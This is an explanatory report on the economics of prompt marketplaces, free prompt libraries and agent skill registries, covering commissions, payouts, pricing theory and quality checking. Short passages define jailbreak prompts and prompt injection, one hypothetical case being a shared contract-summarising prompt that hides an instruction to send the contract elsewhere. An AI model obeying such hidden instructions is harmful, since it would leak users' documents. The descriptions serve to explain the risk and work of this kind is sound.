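# Public prompt marketplaces and shared prompt libraries: economics, quality control and misuse

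## What prompts are and where they are sold and shared

A prompt is the text, sometimes with images or files, that someone gives an AI model to get an output. Since 2022, people have sold prompts and given them away, and a range of websites has developed for both purposes. A prompt marketplace is a site where sellers list prompts for sale and the site takes a commission on each sale. A prompt library is a collection that anyone with access can read and reuse, usually for free.

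Engineers used to adapt a model to a new task by retraining it on labelled examples, which took data, computing power and specialist staff. With prompting, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining prompt*, people can instead adapt the same unaltered model by putting ordinary written text before the request. A prompt that works is therefore useful to anyone else with the same task, which makes it worth trading.

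### Templates, system prompts and skills

Prompts worth selling are usually templates, which have marked blanks that each user fills in for a new case. PromptBase, the oldest of the marketplaces, accepts little else. Its *Prompt Submission Guidelines* include an example for making small 3D icons. It begins "Very tiny [KEYWORD] that looks like the iOS emoji", and the rest specifies the material (clay), the background (white), the lighting and the camera angle. The buyer pays for this fixed text, which keeps the style consistent from one icon to the next. With "koala" in the blank, an image model draws a little clay koala seen from above. With "lighthouse", it should draw a matching clay lighthouse from the same angle, so that both icons could be used in one app.

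A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application's developer places before the user's messages. A shop's chatbot might have a system prompt that contains the returns policy and tells it not to discuss other subjects. The customer normally never sees it. Commercial AI services label each piece of text by its source, and Rijo cites work from April 2024 in which OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace trained models to give the developer's rules priority over the user's requests, and both priority over text from web pages. Models learn this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. They process everything as text, and nothing in their architecture separates instructions from material they are only supposed to read.

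An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. Agents have their own kind of shared prompt, called a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *Inside the Skill Market*, taking it from the AI company Anthropic. The only required file is SKILL.md, which has a name and description at the top and instructions below. Templates, reference documents and scripts are optional. The agent picks a skill by comparing its description with the task, reads the instructions to see whether they apply, follows them, and runs any scripts they call for.

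Skills can handle quite ordinary tasks. Quoter, a short skill on the free library prompts.chat, has the agent search three quotation websites, offer the user five candidates at a time, and correct a common error on such sites, in which a character's line is presented as the author's own opinion (for example, Sherlock Holmes's words as Arthur Conan Doyle's view). Most skills are longer but still compact. Among 11,497 skills for software work, Cao and colleagues measured an average of 2,078 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a maximum of 37,499. About half had no usage instructions, and about half had no examples.

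### Jailbreaks and injections

Two sorts of misuse come up throughout this subject, and people often confuse them.

AI developers give their models safeguards, which are training or filters meant to stop harmful output. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model answer requests that its safeguards would otherwise block. The user knows what the prompt is and wants it to work. Any harm mostly falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud that the model helped to write. PromptBase refuses to list any prompt that gets around the rules of the model's maker.

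A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in text that a model processes, that serve someone other than the model's user. In a shared prompt library, the victim is the user. Someone might copy a long prompt for summarising contracts without reading to the end, and so paste in a hidden instruction to send the contract elsewhere. Riley Goodside demonstrated the weakness on 11 September 2022, and Simon Willison named it the next day. In Rijo's account, the original attack instead harmed the developer, because text supplied by a user could override the developer's instructions.

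User complaints are an unreliable way for library operators to find either jailbreak prompts or injections. People who download a jailbreak prompt have no reason to report it, because they wanted it. Users would report an injection if they noticed it, but attackers try to hide it.

### Why use someone else's prompt

People don't need to borrow a prompt for a simple request, but they have reason to for a complicated one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, cite earlier research in which non-experts struggled to write effective prompts, and other work in which a prompt's specificity made a material difference on complex tasks. What they call mega-prompts are therefore popular. These long texts specify the context, goal, constraints, steps and answer format, and take real work to write from scratch.

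Ben Stokes founded PromptBase after needing a prompt to fix spelling mistakes in scanned text, finding none online, and spending hours writing one. In Tiny Projects' *Introducing PromptBase, my next tiny project!* (2022), Stokes wrote that he would have paid "good money" for a ready-made prompt. He added that an efficient prompt costs less to run, because AI companies charge developers by the amount of text. This second reason matters more to businesses than to hobbyists.

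The cost of trial and error is easier to see with images. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the designers of a logo for OctoSQL, an open-source program, spent about $30 on attempts with the image model DALL·E 2. The paper also analyzes 61,467 prompts for Stable Diffusion, another image model. The average prompt was 237 characters long, and only 56 of those characters, less than a quarter, named the thing to be drawn. The rest consisted of about eleven modifiers, which are phrases for style, medium or finish such as "highly detailed" or "8k".

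That measurement is old, and the vocabulary it describes belongs to one early model. The image prompts on the front page of prompts.chat in November 2026 are mostly paragraphs of plain description that draw on knowledge of the subject. A prompt for an imitation tintype, a kind of nineteenth-century photograph on metal, specifies the pour marks and comet streaks that the process leaves on the plate. A text prompt on the same page is for planning where to hang a television, and it includes formulas for viewing distance and a list of the right anchors for each type of wall. Anyone who uses it benefits from the knowledge of a person who understands mounting televisions, and that reason for sharing prompts should outlast any particular model's quirks. Only testing can show whether the borrowed prompt works better than what the user could have typed in two minutes.

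### What changes hands, and who checks it

Buyers at a paid marketplace get the text of the prompt, but cannot see it before paying. On PromptBase, they browse example outputs and buy the prompt behind one they like. PromptBase keeps 20% of the payment as commission. Its staff run every submission to see whether it reproduces the seller's examples, because buyers cannot check this themselves before paying.

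Free communities ask for no payment per prompt and do less checking. AIPRM is a browser extension that adds a menu of prompts, many of them from other users, to ChatGPT. Its staff review some of the prompts and mark them "verified", and AIPRM lists access to that mark among its paid features. FlowGPT began as a similar community, and Li et al. (2024) quote its founding purpose as "a community for anyone to share and discover the best prompts". But by June 2026, Enterprise DNA's software directory entry *FlowGPT* (2026) described a site offering "uncensored" chat and more than a million user-made characters to chat with, including romantic companions. Visitors there mostly use other people's prompts by chatting, without handling the prompts themselves.

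Open collections are free, and anyone may resell their prompts. The largest is prompts.chat, formerly Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, which is hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. Its contents are in the public domain, with no credit required. Anyone can add a prompt on the website, and it is then copied to GitHub automatically. Enterprise DNA's *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* entry shows 177,071 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. But the dataset version held only about 2,050 rows in July 2026, according to Huggngfaecbro's *Datasets*, one user's list on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

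Unlike marketplaces, image galleries such as Lexica show each picture together with its prompt for free. Shen and colleagues describe Lexica's collection as picture-prompt pairs extracted from the chat server where Stable Diffusion users were making images, so much of it is work in progress that users didn't prepare for an audience. The picture is the only evidence of a prompt's quality, though it is fairly good evidence for an image prompt.

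Developers have their own hubs, such as the one run by LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. Programmers can load prompts from it straight into their code. Wang and colleagues also name PromptHub and PromptLayer as services for teams that manage prompts together. The team that puts a prompt into its product does most of the checking. Some AI companies also publish libraries. A 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Prompt library* offered prompts for tasks such as writing Excel formulas and fixing Python code. Anthropic invited submissions from users but displayed no user submissions, so the library was closer to a set of the company's own worked examples than to a community.

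Prompts are also distributed as part of custom GPTs and skills. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and files and shares by link or through OpenAI's store. Other people can use it without seeing the instructions. The format is now on its way out, for reasons relevant to pricing. Skill registries are public sites from which people install skills, and each download includes the skill's whole folder, including any scripts. ClawHub serves one agent program, OpenClaw, while SkillsMP covers skills for Claude, Codex, Gemini and others. Cao and colleagues collected security evaluations from ClawHub along with the skills, so some checking does take place there. Checking is necessary because a skill acts on the user's own files and accounts, which has drawn the attention of attackers.

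| Outlet | What the user gets | Latest size | Date and origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase | Text of a template, for a price | More than 310,000 prompts and 500,000 users | September 2026; site's own figures, in Wang and colleagues |
| AIPRM | Prompts inside ChatGPT, free with paid extras | More than 5,400 prompts and two million users | September 2026; site's own figures, in Wang and colleagues |
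| FlowGPT | Chats with user-made characters | More than one million characters and bots | June 2026; directory listing by Enterprise DNA |
| prompts.chat | Public-domain text | About 2,050 prompts | July 2026; dataset rows shown by Huggngfaecbro |
| Lexica | Images with their prompts | More than 5 million pairs | 2023; Shen and colleagues |
| LangChain's hub | Text that loads into code | Not known | – |
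| Anthropic's library | Examples by the company | Not known | – |
| Custom GPT store | Use of a packaged prompt | Not known | – |
| ClawHub, SkillHub, SkillNet and SkillsMP together | Folders of instructions and scripts | At least 25,139 different skills | June 2026; software-related searches by Cao and colleagues |

These numbers can't be used to rank the outlets, because each outlet counts users and items differently. Even for AIPRM alone, the figure of two million users differs from the 1,000,000 listed on its page in Google's Chrome store, which AIPRM last updated in March 2026. The larger figure may count everyone who ever opened an account, and the smaller one browsers with the extension installed.

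The registries are even harder to size. Cao and colleagues searched four of them with 110 keywords from software engineering and got 775,790 results. After they removed duplicates, 25,139 skills were left. The true total is higher, because they did not search for skills in other fields such as cooking or accountancy, but the raw count does not support an estimate in the hundreds of thousands. Of the 13,564 skills that were clearly about software, 2,067 (about 15%) led to pages that no longer existed.

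### From two prompts to the skill registries

PromptBase opened on 2 June 2022 with two prompts for sale, both for text models. It attracted little interest, and by late July Stokes had nearly dropped the idea. Stokes was then invited to try DALL·E and spent about five hours adapting the site to sell image prompts as well. Sales began within days, according to Tiny Projects' *A Big Pivot* (2022). Image prompts may have helped the business because a picture shows buyers what a prompt can do more clearly than a block of corrected text does.

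Later that year, The Batch's *Prompting DALL·E for Fun and Profit* reported that the site had 50,000 monthly active users. Shen and colleagues report 10,000 registered users by November 2022. Both figures can be correct if most visitors browsed without registering.

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 brought prompting to the general public. Five days later (two weeks, according to the project's own history), the programmer Fatih Kadir Akın started Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, originally as a personal collection, because the first version of ChatGPT didn't save past conversations. FlowGPT followed on 7 February 2023 and drew 4.21 million visits in June 2024. OpenAI opened its store for custom GPTs in January 2024.

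The shift to skills is recent. Cao and colleagues found a marked rise in updates to software skills after December 2025, with 2,042 in January 2026 and general growth through May. Their chart favours recent months because it records each skill only at its latest update, so even a steady market would show some of the same rise. The older sites have changed too. Akın relaunched the free collection as prompts.chat in December 2025, according to the date in Product Hunt's *Fatih Kadir Akın* profile, and by November 2026 the site had sections for bots and skills as well as prompts. PromptBase stayed with prompts but changed how it charges, announcing a monthly subscription, to start on 25 February, aimed at heavy users and at the many prompts on the site that were not selling (PromptBase, 2026).

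## What sellers pay and earn

PromptBase takes a 20% commission on every ordinary sale, so a template that sells for $4.99 leaves the seller about $3.99. Its payout rules determine when the seller can collect that money, which matters because the sums are small.

### From a sale to the bank

When someone buys the template, PromptBase keeps $1.00 and adds about $3.99 to the seller's pending balance. The money becomes available after 72 hours, presumably to leave time for refunds under the site's money-back guarantee.

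Most marketplaces pay sellers through a payment company, and PromptBase has long used Stripe. To receive a Stripe payout from PromptBase, a seller needs an account at least 30 days old and an available balance of $30. Seven sales of the template bring in $27.94, so the seller needs eight. PromptBase pays out on Mondays or on the first of the month, depending on the seller's schedule, and the bank transfer takes another three or four business days. If a seller on the weekly schedule is already over the minimum, the money from a Monday sale normally arrives by the Thursday or Friday of the following week. On the monthly schedule, the money from a sale on the 30th is still on hold when the payout goes out on the 1st, so the seller waits another month.

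Sellers can request an early payout for a fee of $3.99, which is what one sale of the template earns. Someone with four sales and a balance of about $16 would receive about $12, or 60% of what the buyers paid. The payout still takes seven days to process. PromptBase's *September Payout Updates* (2023) announced the fee's reduction from $5 and the single $30 threshold, which replaced separate minimums in nearly 100 currencies. PromptBase says the fee is the average cost of a Stripe payout and that it makes no profit on it. Part of that cost is a flat charge, which takes up a larger share of a small payout.

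Stokes, the site's founder, has since built an alternative. Tiny Projects' *Introducing Zoneless, my new project* (2026) describes a payout system that sends USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar, for about $0.002 per payout. PromptBase sellers who choose it get paid daily with no minimum, so they can collect the money from a single sale. Stokes reported in April 2026 that 73% of creators were choosing it over Stripe. Sellers who want ordinary money still have to exchange the tokens, which may cost something.

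### Fee-free links and a price cap

Two other rules appear in guides for sellers, but PromptBase's payout and submission guides confirm neither of them.

Stackviv's *Prompt Marketplaces*, a guide from an AI tools directory, reports that since June 2025 sellers have kept the full price when a buyer arrives through the seller's own link. G2, a software review site, also lists a 0% fee for direct links. PromptBase mentions only the 20% fee in its payout guide, which is recent enough to cover USDC payouts. The offer is probably real, since two sites describe it in similar terms, but one may have copied the other. A seller can check after one sale through their own link, because the account page shows the net revenue from each sale. Without the fee, six sales of the template would earn $29.94, six cents short of the Stripe minimum.

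The price cap has weaker support. Only Stackviv reports that new sellers can't charge more than $4.99 until they have a track record. PromptBase's submission guidelines list about twenty reasons for declining a prompt, and none concerns price. If the cap exists, a new seller can earn at most $3.99 from a marketplace sale.

### The Select subscription

PromptBase's new subscription, Select, costs $19 a month, or $14 a month on an annual plan. Subscribers can download ten prompts a month from those that sellers have made available, and the seller gets $1 for each download.

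If a subscriber on the monthly plan uses all ten downloads, creators receive $10 and PromptBase keeps $9, or 47%. On the annual plan, PromptBase keeps $4 of the $14, or 29%. Its share rises when subscribers download less. With four downloads on the monthly plan, creators get $4 and PromptBase keeps $15. Creators as a group therefore always receive less than the 80% they would get from ordinary sales.

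Four subscription downloads earn a seller about as much as one sale at $4.99, and it takes nearly six to match the $5.59 that a $6.99 prompt normally earns. Even $1 a download is a gain on a prompt that nobody was buying, since another copy costs the seller nothing. But subscribers may download prompts that they would otherwise have bought at full price. PromptBase argued before the launch, without offering data, that subscribers would be different customers, such as agencies that browse the site but don't buy prompts one at a time. Sellers can guard against lost sales by leaving their better-selling prompts out of the subscription.

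The default settings already do much of that. Unless the seller changes them, Select includes only prompts that are more than 60 days old, cost $6.99 or less and haven't sold in the past 60 days. There are probably many such prompts, since PromptBase built a subscription around them, but it hasn't published the number. In its own example, a creator with 30 prompts in Select, each getting "just a handful of downloads per month", might earn an extra $30 to $50. At $1 per download, that is fewer than two downloads per prompt.

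One cause of unsold prompts dates from the site's first months. In Tiny Projects' *New Prompt Problems* (2022), Stokes wrote that a new prompt got three or four hours in the "newest" section before newer ones pushed it off the screen. After that, buyers were unlikely to find it without searching, because every category listed the all-time bestsellers first. Stokes added a "trending" section and lists of the week's and month's top prompts to give newer prompts a chance, but hesitated to reorder the whole marketplace this way because buyers might see worse prompts and buy less.

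The number of prompts on PromptBase has also grown much faster than the number of users. The site had 207 prompts on 19 August 2022, according to Tiny Projects' *Dollar Mail* (2022), and about 1,000 registered users near the end of that month, according to Tiny Projects' *PromptBase in The Verge!* (2022), or roughly five users per prompt. By September 2026, it had 310,000 prompts and only about 1.6 users per prompt, and some of those users are sellers.

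### Selling packs on general stores

Sellers can also put a collection of prompts in a PDF and sell it through a store for digital goods. Gumroad is the usual choice, and it takes a flat 10%. According to Sacra's *Gumroad 10% pricing reset*, that rate replaced a sliding scale of 3.5% to 8.5% in early 2023. Stackviv also lists the fees at Etsy and at two smaller prompt marketplaces, PromptBazaar and PromptsIdeas. Sell.app's *Pricing Done Right* lists a 3% rate, while Getly, another general store, keeps 20%, as PromptBase does.

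| Store | Fee | Seller's share of $4.99 | Seller's share of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell.app | 3% | $4.84 | $19.40 |
| Gumroad | 10% | $4.49 | $18.00 |
| Etsy | 6.5%, plus $0.20 per listing | $4.47 | $18.50 |
| PromptBazaar | About 19% | $4.04 | $16.20 |
| PromptBase | 20% | $3.99 | $16.00 |
| Getly | 20% | $3.99 | $16.00 |
| PromptsIdeas | 30% | $3.49 | $14.00 |

The table leaves out card-processing charges, which Gumroad adds to its 10% fee but PromptBase does not add to its 20% fee. A charge of 3% plus 30 cents, fairly typical for American online payments, would leave the Gumroad seller about $4.04 from a $4.99 sale, only five cents more than PromptBase pays. On a $20 pack, the Gumroad seller would still earn over a dollar more. The general stores therefore suit packs better than single prompts. Stackviv gives the going price for a bundle of 10 to 50 prompts as $20 to $65.

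Some stores charge a flat monthly fee instead of a commission. Stan costs $29 a month and takes nothing from sales, according to Sacra's *Stan's subscription model for creators*. It becomes cheaper than Gumroad once sales pass $290 a month, which takes 15 packs at $20. Sellfy also advertises a flat monthly fee to people who want to sell ChatGPT prompts. These plans suit beginners poorly, since they would owe the fee even in a month with no sales.

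Access to customers matters more than any of these differences. Even before card charges, a Gumroad seller needs nine sales of a $4.99 prompt to earn what a PromptBase seller earns from ten. Gumroad sellers mostly have to bring their own visitors, whereas PromptBase and Etsy have shoppers who are already searching. A seller with a large mailing list will probably do better on Gumroad. A seller without one pays PromptBase for the chance to be found, but that chance is not very good because the site has 310,000 prompts.

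### What sellers have earned

The one independent estimate of sales on PromptBase is nearly four years old. Shen and colleagues used the sales totals that the site displayed for each seller to calculate that the top 50 sellers had sold about 45,000 prompts for $186,525 over nine months. The average price was $4.15 per prompt, and the average seller in this group made about 100 sales a month, worth $414.

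Shen and colleagues don't say whether they deducted the commission, but they probably didn't. The Batch reported in 2022 that prompts cost between $1.99 and $4.99. If $4.15 were the amount left after commission, the average price would have been about $5.19, above that range. So the sellers most likely kept about $332 of the $414.

The nine months must run into 2023, because PromptBase opened in June 2022. They therefore cover most of the site's early life, including weeks when hardly anyone was buying, so the top sellers were probably earning more than the average by the end. Sellers outside the top 50 sold less. Anyone who repeats the exercise today will also have to allow for Select, because PromptBase counts each $1 download as a sale in a seller's statistics.

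Payout costs give some idea of later trade. In *Zoneless*, the project's launch page on Product Hunt, Stokes, writing as Ben, said Stripe's fees for paying sellers peaked at $9,400 a month. At $3.99 per payout, the average PromptBase gives, that would be about 2,350 payouts a month. Most should have been for at least $30, so sellers were receiving roughly $70,000 a month or more, from sales of at least $88,000. This calculation is rough, and Stokes didn't date the peak, but it suggests that the marketplace grew to several times the size that Shen and colleagues measured, when the top 50 sold about $21,000 a month.

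The figures for early 2026 are less encouraging. Zoneless signed up more than 2,200 sellers and made more than 1,400 payouts in its first three months on PromptBase, according to Tiny Projects. Payouts are daily and have no minimum, so sixteen sellers with sales every day could have received about 90 payouts each, enough to account for the whole total. Even if no seller was paid twice, at least a third of those who signed up received nothing through Zoneless. Some had only just joined, and the largest sellers may have stayed with Stripe. But if the present payout schedule applied throughout, most of these sellers were making very few sales.

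Published income ranges look much better. Stackviv says active sellers with more than 50 good prompts earn $200 to $800 a month and top sellers earn $2,000 to more than $8,000, but it gives no source for either range. In its worked example, a seller has 100 prompts priced at $3, sells each one twice a month, and keeps $480 a month after commission. Two sales a month for every prompt is a lot to assume. If all 310,000 prompts on PromptBase sold that well, the site would make 620,000 sales a month, more than one for every registered user.

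Sellers' own reports are few, and most concern packs sold elsewhere:

- UAMM Daily's *How a Redditor made $340 selling AI Prompt PDFs* (2026) retells the first month of a Reddit user called Cataplasto, who made 14 single sales and three bundle sales.
- In Easy AI Profit's *I Tried Selling AI Prompts on Gumroad for 7 Days* (2026), a blogger sold three copies of a 20-prompt pack and reported earnings of $15 for about eight hours' work, or less than $2 an hour.
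- Digital Revenue Studio's *How Much Can You Realistically Make Selling AI Prompts in the UK* (2026) records 48 product views and no sales in 30 days on Payhip, another general store.
- The developer behind *I built a marketplace for premium AI prompts* offered 11 packs, with a bundle at $99, and had 17 clicks and no sales at the time of writing.

None of these accounts can be treated as typical of sellers in general. Sellers have an obvious reason to write about a good month, and a blog about making money online can also earn money from a post about a failure. But the three sellers with poor results all had very few visitors, and a lower commission wouldn't have helped them.

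Dan Kulkov and Sveta Bay are a better-documented case because they already had a business selling marketing guides. eBiz Facts quotes Bay as saying that the guides had levelled off at $5,000 a month when they released a paid collection of 40 marketing prompts, and that sales then came "pouring in". Bay gives no figure for the prompts. The $10,000 a month in the same account is for the pair's "main product", which seems to be FounderPal, an AI marketing tool. They had noticed that their customers preferred tools to educational material.

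Sellers can also earn by writing prompts to order. PromptBase runs a hiring service and gives the example of a client paying a creator $25 an hour for a custom prompt. At that illustrative rate, one hour would bring in as much as six sales of the $4.99 template, before any fee for the service. A hired seller also knows that somebody wants the prompt before writing it.

### The billion-dollar forecast

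These amounts are hard to reconcile with a widely available industry forecast. Grand View Research's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Marketplace Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* values the market at $1,406 million in 2024 and forecasts that it will reach $10,992 million in 2033.

At $4.15 per prompt, the 2024 figure would mean about 339 million sales in a year, or more than 900,000 a day. In the estimate by Shen and colleagues, the top 50 sellers together sold at a rate of about $249,000 a year, less than 1/5,000 of the 2024 figure. The rough figure for PromptBase at its peak, $88,000 a month, comes to about $1.1 million a year. That is a minimum, but the true amount would have to be more than a thousand times higher to match the 2024 figure.

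Gumroad provides another comparison that doesn't depend on PromptBase. Sacra puts Gumroad's revenue at $1.8 million a month after the move to a 10% fee, which implies sales of about $18 million a month, or $216 million a year, across all products, including e-books, courses and software. If the forecast counted only purchased prompts, prompt sales in 2024 would have been more than six times Gumroad's total sales.

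The forecast must therefore cover something much broader. Grand View Research profiles ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Anthropic, AIPRM and FlowGPT, but not PromptBase. Its revenue estimates begin in 2021, the year before PromptBase opened, and its description of the market includes systems that let companies manage their own private prompts. The public summary doesn't define which revenue qualifies, and the full report costs $4,950 or more. The total probably includes a lot of spending on AI software with prompt features, and very little of that money would reach people selling $4.99 templates.

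## Setting a price or giving prompts away

Most sellers earn little from prompts, partly because selling a prompt's text reveals it to the buyer, and anyone who has the text can copy it for free. A prompt's author can still sell the text, charge people to use the prompt without showing it to them, or give it away and seek some other benefit.

### Buying something unread

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. PromptBase hides a prompt's text until someone pays because, if it printed the whole icon template beside the sample icons, visitors could paste it into an image model and leave without paying.

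Sample outputs help a good deal with image prompts, because the picture is what the buyer wants. But sellers choose their best results, and the samples can't show whether the template works as well for "lighthouse" as for "koala". Samples help less with text prompts. A buyer can't tell whether a sample contract summary is good without reading the original contract, and their own contracts may be quite different. The seller of a very long prompt can also show an extract, but the icon template is too short for that, since any useful extract would be most of the product.

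Reading the whole prompt wouldn't tell a buyer how good it is either. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that shoppers can judge by inspection, such as a dress, from those they can judge only by using them, such as tinned tuna, which economists call experience goods. Prompts are experience goods because, as van Wyk, Bekker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Protect Your Prompts*, the same prompt can produce different responses each time, and a small change of wording may alter the result a lot or not at all. A careful buyer would want to run the prompt several times on their own material, which they can't do on PromptBase without buying it.

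Refunds and seller reputation make buying a prompt less risky. But buyers still have the text after a refund, so refunds on demand let people read prompts for free, while requiring proof that the prompt failed gives honest buyers less protection. Reputation works better for established sellers, who have future sales to lose. Newcomers may need to start with low prices or free samples. Many buyers will accept the risk at a price of $4.99.

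### How bad prompts can drive out good ones

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to prompts, with one change.

Suppose a good prompt for summarising contracts is worth $8 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and half of those on sale are good. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $4. A good prompt takes ten hours to write and test, and its author wants $250 for the work. With 50 expected sales, the author needs $5 from each. Buyers won't pay that much, so some authors of good prompts stop. Once only a quarter of the prompts are good, buyers will pay at most $2, and more of these authors stop. The authors of bad prompts stay, because a prompt that took five minutes to write is profitable at almost any price.

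In this example, good authors stay only if at least five in eight prompts are good. A 20% commission raises that threshold to nearly four in five, because buyers then have to pay $6.25 for the author to receive $5. The commission may still be worth paying if the marketplace spends it on keeping bad prompts out.

In Akerlof's case, the owner of a good car keeps it when the price is too low, but the author of a finished prompt gains nothing by withdrawing it. Good old prompts therefore stay on sale, and the loss is in new prompts that nobody writes and old ones that nobody updates. This loss is hard to see from outside, because the size of a catalogue of 310,000 prompts doesn't show whether it is getting better or worse.

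### Why prices haven't fallen to zero

Competition tends to push a product's price towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which for a prompt is nothing. Van Wyk and colleagues argue that a prompt is effectively in the public domain once someone has sold it, because the buyer can resell it for less to thousands of others. They say that this should drive the price to zero, and that in practice it had prevented a market from forming.

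The claim about practice was wrong when they made it in June 2023. PromptBase had been open for a year, and its top sellers were making regular sales. Asking prices there haven't collapsed since. The Batch gave a range of $1.99 to $4.99 for 2022, and *Online Prompt Pricing based on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Hierarchical Stackelberg Game* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives $2.99 to $6.99. But asking prices don't show whether prompts sell, and PromptBase's subscription now offers slow-selling prompts at ten for $19.

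Prices hold up partly because finding a free copy takes time. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, fifteen minutes of searching costs $5, as much as the prompt. A cheap copy from an unknown reseller also raises the same doubts about quality as the original.

Free alternatives probably hold prices down more than resold copies do, because a buyer can look through prompts.chat or write a passable prompt themselves. The most a seller can charge therefore depends on how much time the prompt saves compared with those options, regardless of how long it took to write. If it saves half an hour for a buyer who values their time at $20 an hour, it is worth $10 to them, or at most $5 if they think there's an even chance it won't work.

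Selling prompts in packs can increase revenue. Suppose one customer would pay $6 for a prompt that writes job adverts and $2 for one that writes newsletters, and another would pay the reverse. At $6 each, the seller makes two sales and earns $12. At $2 each, four sales bring in $8. If the seller offers both prompts as a pack for $8, both customers buy it and the seller earns $16. Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson worked out the general case in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999). Large bundles work well for products like prompts because adding an item costs the seller nothing, and because the amount customers would pay for a bundle varies proportionally less than the amount they would pay for single items.

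### A pricing model tested on simulated prompts

Li and colleagues object that sellers on PromptBase set prices alone and that the site takes the same 20% whatever the prompt. In their system, the marketplace bundles image prompts and calculates what the buyer pays and what the seller gets.

The marketplace first has to decide which categories to recommend without knowing which are best. Li and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can learn what a machine pays only by playing it, and playing a poor machine uses up a turn that could have gone to a better one. Here, the machines are 80 prompt categories. In every round, the program chooses the four categories with the highest average quality so far, takes four prompts from each, scores their images and updates the averages.

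The price comes from a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and the others respond. The buyer offers a price per unit of detail in the prompts. The marketplace decides how much of that to pass on, and each seller then decides how much detail to supply. The solution starts with the seller and works backwards. If p is the seller's pay per unit of detail, q is the category's average quality, and a and b are numbers describing the seller's costs, the seller earns most by supplying this much detail:

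(p − bq) / (2aq)

Sellers provide more detail when they are paid more and less when their costs are higher. The marketplace sets the pay knowing how sellers will respond, and the buyer makes an offer knowing how both will respond. Extra detail is always worth something to the buyer, but each unit adds less value than the one before.

Li and colleagues had no market data on the costs or on how much buyers value detail, so they chose ranges and default values, and the results depend heavily on these choices. Consider, for example, a single category with q = 0.8, a = 0.25 and b = 0.4, and their default costs for the marketplace. If the buyer's value for detail is set to 1, then under their equations the buyer pays 0.51 per unit and the seller receives 0.39, so the marketplace keeps 23%. If it is set to 10, the top of their range, the buyer pays 1.92 and the seller receives 0.96, so the marketplace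 keeps half.

The tests involved no real buyers or sellers. Li and colleagues used 20,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as the prompts for sale. They used four image models to produce 80,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, with automated scores in place of customers' opinions. Their method of choosing categories beat random choice and came close to a program that was given every category's quality in advance. But they assigned one image model to each category, and two of the models scored much higher than the other two. Much of what their method learned may therefore have been which image models were better.

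The model also leaves out most of what makes prompts hard to price. In it, the marketplace can measure quality automatically, buyers know what they are getting, and nobody resells anything. Sellers choose how much detail to write after learning the pay, whereas real sellers have usually finished the prompt before they list it.

The recommendation half is closer to something a marketplace could use. On PromptBase, lists of all-time bestsellers hid new prompts, and a bandit program can show new prompts to some buyers to see whether they sell. The version Li and colleagues tested always picks the current leaders, so a category with an unlucky start could stay hidden. A real marketplace would need to reserve some places for newcomers.

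### Running the prompt for the buyer

Sellers can also keep the text and charge for its use. Van Wyk and colleagues outline two ways to do this but did not build or test either. In the simpler one, the buyer gets a prompt with a readable opening and an encrypted core. A program between the buyer and the AI service decrypts the core, and the model gets a final instruction to forget the text after using it. This protection is weak, and van Wyk and colleagues acknowledge that people had already found ways to extract prompts from models.

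The more elaborate method limits each purchase to one use. In one version, the buyer gets an encrypted prompt and a single-use token, and submits both on an intermediary's site. The intermediary checks the token, decrypts the prompt, sends it to the model, returns the result and cancels the token. The seller can sell the same prompt to any number of people.

Hosting the prompt solves much of the pricing problem. A customer could try the contract prompt on one of their own contracts before paying for more, and they would have no text to resell. But the host has to pay the AI company for every run, so it needs to charge by use or by subscription. The customer can't adapt the wording or check it for hidden instructions, and has to send the contract through another company. If the host closes, the customer loses access to the prompt.

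### Who pays for free libraries

A free library doesn't have the inspection problem, because anyone can read a prompt and try it. Sharing a prompt also takes only a few minutes, and someone who wrote it for their own job has already benefited from it. The library still has to pay for its website and any checking it does. AIPRM pays for these by selling subscriptions to some of the people its free prompts attract.

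Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that programmers who give away code can gain job prospects and the respect of their peers, especially when other people can see how good the work is and who did it. A prompt does less for its author's reputation because it is often short and hard to judge, and prompts.chat lets people reuse its contents without credit. The organiser of a collection may benefit more, since a project with 177,000 GitHub stars looks impressive on a CV.

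Other authors give prompts away to promote something they sell. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) examined authors who advertised their custom GPTs on an outside listing site and found that a substantial proportion wanted visitors for their blogs or paid web services. Those authors need a prompt that people will click on, and such a prompt may not work well.

AI companies have a more direct reason to give prompts away. Anthropic earns money when people use its models, so a free prompt that shows someone how to fix Python code can bring in revenue. People who sell prompts therefore compete with companies that benefit when prompts are free.

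### The GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store combined these approaches on a very large scale. Builders kept their instructions hidden, users paid nothing extra, and OpenAI promised to pay the builders. Users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs between their announcement in November 2023 and the store's opening on 10 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. At first, only customers on paid ChatGPT plans could use the store, which gave others a reason to subscribe. Axios' *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots* (2024) called it "more of a directory than a store" because builders couldn't charge for their GPTs.

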